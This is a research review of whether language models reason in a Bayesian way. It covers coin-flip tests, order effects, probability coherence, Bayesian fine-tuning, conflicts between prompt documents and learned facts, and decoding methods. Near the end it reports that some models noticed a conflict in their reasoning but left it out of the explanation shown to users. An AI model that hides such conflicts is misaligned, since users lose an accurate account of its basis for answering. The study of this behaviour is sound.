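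### Coin flips

Researchers can calculate the exact posterior for coin flips instead of fitting one. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models with prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". All the models initially favoured heads. Stating a different bias in the prompt hardly affected models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent. Example flips worked better, with three improving the forecasts considerably, though even 100 did not remove the error. The preference for heads may be reasonable for predicting text, though not for predicting coins, if people who write about coin flips mention heads more often.

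One result from Gupta and colleagues suggests that the models' updates are faulty, although they attribute most of the errors to poor priors. They showed the models 50 flips from a coin with 75 per cent heads, followed by 50 from a coin with 25 per cent. They then fitted an update that multiplies all earlier counts, including the prior's, by a factor d before adding each new flip. Ordinary updating has d = 1, but the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, which means the models discounted earlier flips. In a long sequence, the total weight of the flips is 1/(1 − d), which is equivalent to about eight flips for Llama-3.1-8B (d = 0.88) and about two for its instruction-tuned version (d = 0.47).

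If d is 0.5, a single tail after a long run of heads lowers the forecast for heads from nearly 1 to 0.5. Under ordinary updating with u = t = 1, a tail after 50 heads lowers it only from 0.98 to 0.96.

But this coin changed halfway through. Someone who expected changes would be right to discount old flips, much as a Kalman filter with process noise discounts old observations. The fit therefore shows that the models did not follow the rule for a fixed coin, but it does not show that their discounting was a mistake. Fitting d to sequences from a coin that never changes would be a better test. Heavy discounting would also help explain why 100 flips from a fixed coin did not remove the error.

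The researchers also tested whether attention controls the size of the update. They placed flips from one coin in the middle of a sequence of flips from another. The total attention to each group was almost uncorrelated with where the model's estimate fell within the exact posterior (correlations of 0.02 and −0.03). This counts against a simple link between the amount of attention and the quality of the estimate, but estimates that are much too low and much too high fall at opposite ends of the posterior, so attention could increase both kinds of error without producing a correlation.

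*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on flips of coins with a fixed bias. Over 100 flips, the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Small models also gave visibly different forecasts when the same flips came one per turn instead of all at once. The prompt asked for a prediction of the next flip, and the paper used the probability of the answer "heads" as the model's estimate of the coin's bias. But if a coin lands heads three times in four, the best prediction is always heads, so a model trained to give the best answer could seem to over-update even if its internal estimate were exactly 0.75.

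In another of their tasks, the models saw a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted the rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve. The predictions were bound to fall somewhat short of the exact calculation, which used the full distribution of ratings for each type, because the models received only averages. Still, a model can apparently update a belief well but use it poorly when making predictions.

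### Order and drift

Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a forecaster who treats an endless sequence this way makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a prior over some hidden θ, for whom the items are independent once θ is known. Such a forecaster must satisfy

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

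for every k. In other words, given the data so far, the forecast for the next item is also the forecast for any later one.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, illustrate the requirement with a drug trial. Someone who has results for 50 of 100 patients might ask a language model to generate the rest. The generated results add no information about the drug, so under Bayes' rule they should not change the model's forecast for another patient on average.

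Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT models received 50 coin flips as context and generated more. Over 25 generated flips, most models showed no clear drift, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent over 100 flips. With numbers from a Gaussian distribution, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a made-up medical task. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, uncertainty about the coin also shrank more slowly with the number of flips than Bayes' rule requires, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few flips.

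*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that networks designed to ignore the order of past examples can still drift. A forecaster who raised the probability of heads by 0.01 after every flip, whatever the result, would ignore the order of the flips and still drift.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian, but their results count only against Bayesian inference that treats the items as exchangeable. A Bayesian who thinks that someone may swap the coin could forecast 0.75 for the next flip and closer to 0.5 for the hundredth, and would fail their test. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, too, examples in a prompt depend on their neighbours, so even exact inference could be sensitive to order. Ordinary text rarely consists of independent draws, so a model trained on it might reasonably assign probability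 to patterns and changes. The error would then be in the model's prior for the task rather than in its updating. But researchers have to specify that prior in advance, or the Bayesian account could fit any result.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the order of examples affects a model's forecasts and calculate how much loss this adds. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.5, and the model gives 0.6 with the examples in one order and 0.4 in another. The expected loss of each forecast is 0.029 bits higher than that of the correct one, while their average has no excess loss. In general, the expected excess loss from using a single order is the excess loss of the averaged forecast plus a non-negative penalty for order.

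After 256 random zeros and ones, Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts were on average 0.020 bits worse than the exact Bayesian forecast, and Qwen2.5-14B's were 0.011 bits worse. With four symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The binary gaps are small, but an ideal forecaster who has seen 256 examples does only about 1/(2 × 256) nats, or 0.003 bits, worse than one who knows the true probability. By the same approximation, the 7B model's binary forecasts are as good as those of an ideal forecaster who has seen roughly 30 examples.

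Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a forecaster who uses only the observed frequencies. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian forecasts, especially after few examples, when observed frequencies give a probability of zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared. After many examples, the two kinds of forecast are nearly the same, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for drift by having Llama-3.1-8B answer each common-sense multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The model's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five independently generated answers removed most of the shift, and fine-tuning against drift also reduced it. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale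 but doesn't prove one. Even a true martingale can be uninformative. If a model chose A with probability 0.7 and then repeated its first answer forever, its average probability for A would stay at 0.7, although the repetition has nothing to do with the question.

The martingale property also gives a test of written reasoning that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A Bayesian's next change in belief should average zero, whatever the current belief is. He and Shirado (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used a regression to measure violations of this rule and found that reasoning could entrench a model's initial view. The settings more prone to entrenchment included GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompts and forecasting questions. On questions with known answers, the size of the violation predicted accuracy.

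### Probabilities that should agree

A Bayesian's probabilities must also be consistent with each other at any one time. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' probability judgments often broke simple rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to one. The errors resembled people's, and Zhu and Griffiths connect them to a theory in which people judge a probability by mentally sampling a few cases. Estimates from a few samples vary most when the probability is near one half, and the models' repeated answers showed the same pattern.

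In October 2026, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z)

where the model has to infer z from records in the prompt. Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that a news source is careful, and says that a claim is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. The claim's overall probability should then be 0.78. A direct answer of 0.80 would differ from this by 0.12 in log-odds.

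The table gives average differences of this kind. The persistent gap is the difference that remains after correcting for random variation between three wordings of a question. It is a root mean square, so a few large differences can make it bigger than the average gap.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Average error against the exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
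| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but much of GLM's seems to be noise. Averaging several answers would reduce that noise but leave Gemini's persistent gap. When the prompt for a synthetic problem stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. The gaps were largest for claims with several linked parts where the reliability of the sources was described only in words, reaching 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

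The most coherent models still made sizeable errors. Correct calculation from a wrong prior, or from a wrong estimate of the evidence's strength, gives a coherent but wrong answer. Some error was also unavoidable, because words such as "usually" don't specify an exact number. Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so a gap can flag an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the right one. However, these models reason in text before they answer, so their coherence may come from written arithmetic and is little evidence about what attention or residual connections compute.

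### Training models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner

A wrong prior is relatively easy to correct. More examples can outweigh it, and steering or a constant added to the logits can shift it. These remedies don't correct a model that fails to learn from further examples. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026) reports this failure. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and is then told which one the user prefers. The 624 possible users differ in how they value departure time, duration, stops and price, so the researchers could calculate the exact posterior after every round.

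An assistant that used this posterior chose correctly 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five. Eight language models scored between 37 and 58 per cent after five rounds, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and most hardly improved after the first round. Human participants scored 47 per cent. Neither extending the conversation to 30 rounds nor prompting the models to reason step by step helped meaningfully. The extra rounds should have helped if a poor prior were the only problem, so the models probably fail to update properly or to use what they have learned.

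Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models. They trained one version of each on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another on the user's true choices. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Model | Original | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Bayesian assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
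| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The models trained on the Bayesian assistant agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The training also carried over to recommending hotels and to a web-shopping task with real products.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian assistant's guesses teach a model to remain uncertain. The guesses are also less noisy than the true choices, which probably helps too. With unlimited data, training on the true choices would also lead to the posterior predictive, by the cross-entropy argument. But early in a conversation, the true choice depends on preferences that nobody could infer yet, so the same evidence can come with different answers. The assistant always gives the same answer to the same evidence, which makes its rule easier to learn from a limited number of conversations.

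Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* that the version of Gemma fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant made the same recommendation as the assistant 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version fine-tuned on true choices. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either. When the Bayesian-trained version was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 per cent to the assistant's second choice and 17 per cent to the assistant's last choice. The version trained on true choices gave them 48 and 26 per cent when it was wrong.

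Tsvilodub and colleagues also used linear probes to recover beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers. These beliefs were more accurate in the Bayesian-trained version, whose recommendations were about as good as its beliefs allowed. The version trained on true choices had less accurate beliefs, and its recommendations did not use all the information in them. Copying the Bayesian-trained version's beliefs into this version moved its recommendations closer to the assistant's, but not as close as those of the Bayesian-trained version. The remaining error apparently came from how the model turned its beliefs into choices.

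## When the prompt contradicts learned knowledge

Training gives a language model a strong prior that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If a document in the prompt names London instead, the prior and the evidence favour different answers, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. The model's reply shows which had more weight. Researchers can estimate the prior by asking the same question without the document.

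Suppose a drug's maximum daily dose is 30 mg, but a document wrongly gives it as 45 mg. For simplicity, assume these are the only possible answers, and that a document is 20 times as likely to give 45 mg when the true dose is 45 mg as when it is 30 mg. A confident model and an unsure one then update as follows.

| | Confident model | Unsure model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 30 mg without the document | 0.99 | 0.60 |
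| Prior log-odds of 30 mg | 4.60 | 0.41 |
| Evidence from the document | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Posterior log-odds of 30 mg | 1.60 | −2.59 |
| Probability of 30 mg with the document | 0.83 | 0.07 |

The log-odds change by the same amount in both models, but only the unsure model changes its answer. Bayes' rule therefore predicts that false documents will mislead a model with a strong prior less often. Almost any rule that gives some weight to memory predicts this too, so a more demanding test is whether the log-odds shift by the same amount in both models.

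### Confidence and the adoption of false answers

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six language models almost 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. They then repeated each question with a document that gave an altered answer. The altered numbers ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it, and a name such as Bob Green became Rob Greene in the mildest version and Blob Lawnface in the most absurd.

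When a model's own answer was right and the document in the prompt was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent. Both followed the document about 90 per cent of the time when only the document was right. Models adopted an answer less often the further it was from their own. For example, GPT-4o initially gave the maximum dose of olanzapine as 20 mg, when the right answer was 30 mg. It switched when a document gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

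Confidence also had the predicted effect. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of the model's original answer, adoption was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. These figures come from straight-line fits, but Bayes' rule predicts a curve. With the evidence from the drug example, raising the prior probability of the model's answer from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the probability of the document's answer only from 0.95 to 0.93, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 would lower it from 0.69 to 0.17. Wu and colleagues grouped the probabilities into ten equal ranges, so that whole second drop falls within the last range. Their results support the predicted direction of the effect but can't test its size.

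They also improved the answers by ranking the model's confidence with and without the document, each against its usual level, and keeping the answer with the higher rank. On questions where exactly one source was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. It copied wrong documents about a third as often as before, but wrongly kept its own answer four times as often. The gain suggests that GPT-4o had not made full use of its own confidence. However, the test contained far more false documents than ordinary searches return, so some of the gain may come from adjusting to an unusually unreliable source.

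A reply can stay the same even though the forecast behind it changes considerably. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore measured the change in the whole forecast. Their persuasion score for a context c and a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ P(a | c, q) log [P(a | c, q) / P(a | q)]

where the sum runs over possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts with and without the context. Its average over many contexts is the question's susceptibility score, which equals the mutual information between context and answer. In the drug example, the same document has a persuasion score of 0.63 nats for the unsure model and 0.33 for the confident one, so the score depends on the prior as well as the evidence. It also ignores direction, because a document that made the model favour some third answer could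 score just as high. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, address this with a score for how far a context shifts the forecast towards a chosen target.

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and things. On open-ended questions, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was significantly less susceptible to the prompt for real names than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was only −0.23. Names that often appeared with their answers mostly had low susceptibility, while it varied widely among names that rarely did.

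### Newer models

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a given film. In one condition, a sentence with a wrong answer came directly before the question. In another, the model answered first and then received a message saying that a new source disagreed and gave the wrong answer. On 100 of the questions, a third prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often models adopted the wrong answer. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "popular" subjects are the third with the most.

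| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, popular | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, popular | Told to use own knowledge, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

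Given the sentence alone, four of the models adopted almost every wrong answer, however well known the subject was. They may have treated the sentence as evidence strong enough to overwhelm any prior. But they may instead have treated it as a premise the user wanted them to accept, in which case their replies reveal little about their beliefs.

Once the models had given their own answers, they were less likely to change them for popular facts than for less popular ones, as the simple account predicts. The difference between the conditions is harder to explain. A model's own earlier answer contains no new evidence, so repeating it shouldn't change a Bayesian's belief. The remark about a disagreeing source may also have made the wrong answer look more doubtful. Page views are also a rough measure of confidence. Without a document, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions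 correctly, so there was often no correct belief for a document to contradict.

Jeripity Venkata describes a 2024 study by Marjanović and colleagues in which a fact's tendency to change predicted the model's resistance to a contradicting prompt better than the fact's popularity did. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises this work and reports that changeable facts were harder to override. A Bayesian would expect the opposite, because a document is often more recent than the model's training data.

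Luo, Rath and colleagues tested five models in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026): GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They kept only questions on psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Another language model wrote a convincing document supporting one of the wrong answers to each question. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually chose the document's answer, although GPT and Claude kept the correct answer more often than the others. The models adopted wrong answers least often on an existing test whose documents contained openly absurd statements.

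Document quality also explains an older disagreement. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer about 47 per cent of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues later found that models followed a false document about 96 per cent of the time. The 2021 study replaced a single name in a genuine passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. The later study used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer throughout. Under Bayes' rule, a passage that still partly supports the original answer is weaker evidence against it than one that consistently supports the wrong answer.

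### Heads that recall and heads that copy

At the end of "The capital of Poland is", the direct path carries only the token "is", so any information about Poland has to arrive through attention. This conflicts with reading the residual connection as the prior and attention as the evidence, because "Warsaw" would then have to come from the residual connection.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, which produced about 63,000 prompts that stated a false capital. Pythia-1.4B gave the learned capital more often for countries that were common in its training text. Yu and colleagues decomposed the logits into contributions and identified a "memory head" that favoured the learned capital and an "in-context head" that favoured the stated one.

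They then multiplied the memory head's values by −0.7, which reverses and weakens its contribution. If the head had added 1 to the log-odds of Warsaw over London, it would now subtract 0.7. The model gave the stated capital on 86 per cent of prompts, up from 26 per cent, and the learned capital on 4 per cent, down from 43 per cent. Getting the model to favour the learned capital was harder, and the best setting raised the share of learned capitals only to 50 per cent.

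The same change to the memory head did not work on a broader set of facts, where the model gave both the learned answer and the answer stated in the prompt less often. The head mostly promotes geographical words, so it provides much of the prior for this task but isn't a general store of learned knowledge.

Recall itself combines contributions from several parts of the model. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads attended to "Colosseum" and raised the logits of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to "country" and raised the logits of many countries. Mixed heads did both, and feed-forward sublayers also raised many countries. Suppose the first group adds 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the second adds 2 to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy"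 then gains 4, while "Rome" and "Spain" gain 2 each, although each group raised its two words equally.

The heads that attended to the subject often retrieved facts irrelevant to the question. A prompt about Michael Jordan's country still raised the score for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues build on earlier evidence that feed-forward sublayers in the early layers add many facts to the vector at the subject's position, before the model has processed the rest of the question. Later attention heads then move some of these facts to the last position. Learned knowledge therefore passes through both kinds of sublayer, and attention moves it just as it moves words from a document.

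A model can also give a learned answer because it suppresses the one in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Although the model completed all the original facts correctly, it gave the redefined answer 96 per cent of the time. Attention sublayers contributed more than feed-forward sublayers to the difference between the two answers' logits.

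Two heads accounted for about 70 per cent of the contributions in favour of the learned answer. Both attended mainly to the false word, here "Google", and lowered its logit instead of raising that of "Apple". The same heads suppress repeated names in the Lee and Evelyn example. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of learned answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent. Stronger attention to the false word made the model less likely to output it, so attention weights can't be a simple measure of the reliability a model assigns to a word.

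Lowering the logit for "Google" raises the log-odds of "Apple" over "Google" just as much as raising the logit for "Apple" by the same amount. The interpretation differs, though, because a head that lowers whatever word the prompt has just supplied is reducing the evidence, which requires no stored knowledge of who made the iPhone. Ortu and colleagues also found that learned answers won more often when the two words were similar in meaning. In ClashEval, by contrast, models adopted the supplied answer more often when it was close to their own. These results may not conflict, because similarity between words isn't the same as plausibility, and an instruction to redefine something isn't evidence about the world.

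This division of labour between heads may not be typical of newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

Transformers therefore don't, in general, keep the prior in the residual connection and the context in attention. Researchers can still compare the total support for a learned answer with the total support for one stated in the prompt, because contributions to the logits add up wherever they come from. The residual connection can also carry a prior in a narrower sense. If earlier layers have already retrieved the learned answer "Warsaw", the residual stream contains it when a later head copies "London" from the prompt. "Warsaw" is then a prior relative to that head, although attention and feed-forward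 sublayers produced it.

### A direction that selects the source

In an ordinary knowledge conflict, it's often unclear which answer the user wants. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) removed this ambiguity by pairing a false statement such as "Paris is in England" and a question about where Paris is with an instruction either to use the statement or to ignore it. After fine-tuning, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 followed the instructions with 85 to 95 per cent accuracy.

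They then copied attention outputs between prompts that differed only in the instruction, to find the layers that affected the choice. In each model they found one direction in one layer that encoded which source to follow. Changing the model's activity along this direction switched it between the learned answer and the answer stated in the prompt. The direction also worked in versions of the same models without the fine-tuning, and on prompts with no instruction. Models that separated the two kinds of answer more clearly along this direction performed the task better.

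This is stronger evidence for a general control than the memory head, which failed outside geography. The control could represent how reliable the document is, like the gain of a Kalman filter. It could also represent which question to answer, because "Where is Paris?" and "Where is Paris according to this text?" have different correct answers. The experiment had two instructions, each corresponding to a separate value along the direction. Evidence for the first reading would have to show the value changing gradually with a source's reliability while the question stayed the same.

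### Context-aware decoding

Another way to change the balance is to adjust the final probabilities. When Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document listing Argentina's three World Cup wins, the model still answered that Argentina had won two. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for each new token, once with the document c and once without it. It then combines the two sets of logits:

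new logits = (1 + α) × logits with c − α × logits without c

With α = 0, this is ordinary decoding. To see what a positive α does, let x be the question together with the answer so far, and let y be a possible next token. If the two forecasts are related by Bayes' rule, then

P(y | c, x) ∝ P(y | x) P(c | y, x)

so the ratio of the forecast with the document to the forecast without it is proportional to the likelihood P(c | y, x). Multiplying the ordinary forecast by this ratio raised to the power α gives

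P(y | x) P(c | y, x)^(1+α)

The prior still has a weight of 1, while the evidence now has a weight of 1 + α. This is an α-posterior, as described earlier, with an exponent greater than one.

Suppose the model gives "two" and "three" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without the document, and 0.6 and 0.4 with it. The document lowers the odds of "two" over "three" from 9 to 1.5, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9/1.5 = 6 in favour of "three". With α = 1, the method squares this ratio to 36. The odds of "two" become 9/36 = 1/4, so "three" has a probability of 0.8. As with any softmax, this calculation can be read as Bayesian whether or not the model performs Bayesian inference.

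Shi and colleagues tested the method with α = 1 on questions whose documents contained either the original answer or a substituted one. They also asked models to end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word, such as "Better late than early". The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the requested one, without and with the method.

| Model | Substituted answer | Original answer | Changed proverb |
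|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| OPT 30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 28.4 → 41.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

The improvement was large for LLaMA and OPT, which had no instruction tuning. FLAN-T5 already followed documents well, and it did slightly worse when the documents contained the original answer. Shi and colleagues attribute this to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the same questions.

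A fixed α can also do harm when the document and the model agree. *CoCoA* (2025) calls this over-correction. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.95 without the document and 0.90 with it, perhaps because the document discusses several other subjects. With α = 1, the method treats this small drop as evidence against the answer and lowers its probability to 0.81. AdaCAD, an adaptive version, sets the weight at each step from the difference between the forecasts with and without the document, so it changes little when they nearly agree. But a false document can also produce a large difference, and the size of the difference doesn't show which forecast is right.

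*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) puts methods of this type into one family,

q(y) ∝ P(y | x)^(1−τ) P(y | c, x)^τ

where τ = 1 is ordinary decoding and τ = 0 ignores the document. Context-aware decoding has τ = 1 + α. If the document about Argentina were wrong, using τ = 2 would raise the false answer from 0.4 to 0.8, while τ = 0.5 would lower it to 0.21. The paper's main criticism is that the existing methods assume the document is trustworthy and only decide how strongly to use it.

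These methods help explain two common errors. A model gives an answer that its document doesn't support when the learned log-odds outweigh the evidence, as LLaMA did with the World Cup. It repeats a document's mistake when the evidence outweighs a correct prior. Giving documents more weight reduces the first error but increases the second. The 2026 studies found that newer models readily adopt false statements, so the second error now seems more pressing for short factual questions.

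### Reliable sources and explicit instructions

A model has to judge how reliable a document is before it can give the document the right weight. Suppose a careful source always gives the true answer, and a careless one picks at random from ten possible answers. If a source is careful with probability r, its statement favours the stated answer over any particular alternative by a factor of

1 + 10r / (1 − r)

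The likelihood ratio in favour of the prompt's answer is 91 for a source with r = 0.9 and 11 for one with r = 0.5. If the prior odds in favour of the learned answer are 99 to 1, the source with r = 0.9 makes the two answers almost equally likely, while the source with r = 0.5 leaves the learned answer ahead by 9 to 1.

The statement is also evidence about whether the source is careful. If the stated answer had a prior probability of 0.01, a careful source would have given it with probability 0.01 and a careless one with probability 0.1. The probability that the source is careful then falls from 0.9 to 0.47. A Bayesian reader would therefore trust the source less and give its other statements less weight. This could explain why models reject absurd answers, but none of these studies tested whether models also discount the rest of the document.

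Luo and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of their documents by writing them as social-media posts, encyclopaedia entries or scientific articles. They asked models to use the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet. Format had little effect on how often most models carried out the task, but Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often as the format became more formal, possibly because the more formal documents were longer and contained more false detail. Plausibility had a clearer effect, with models flagging almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

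Instructions can change a model's reply without changing its beliefs. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to answer only from the document, they adopted its answer in essentially every case. This was correct, because the question was then about what the document said, and prior beliefs about a film's director were irrelevant. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini adopted the false answer in only 6 to 12 per cent of cases, so the document had not erased what they had learned. Llama and DeepSeek still adopted it in more than half of cases. The instruction to use their own knowledge also warned that the document might contain errors, so it changed both the question and the apparent reliability of the source.

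Higher stakes can change how people act on a belief without changing the belief itself. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a dose might mention it in private notes but refuse to print it in a leaflet for patients, where a mistake would do more harm. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were less willing to carry out tasks with higher stakes.

A single probability also can't show whether there is a conflict. Log-odds of zero could mean that the model has no evidence for either answer, or that strong learned knowledge and a strong document cancel out. To warn the user, a model has to keep track of both sources after combining them. On the multiple-choice questions, the models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of the explanations they gave with their answers. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning, so they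 often detected a conflict but left it out of the explanation.
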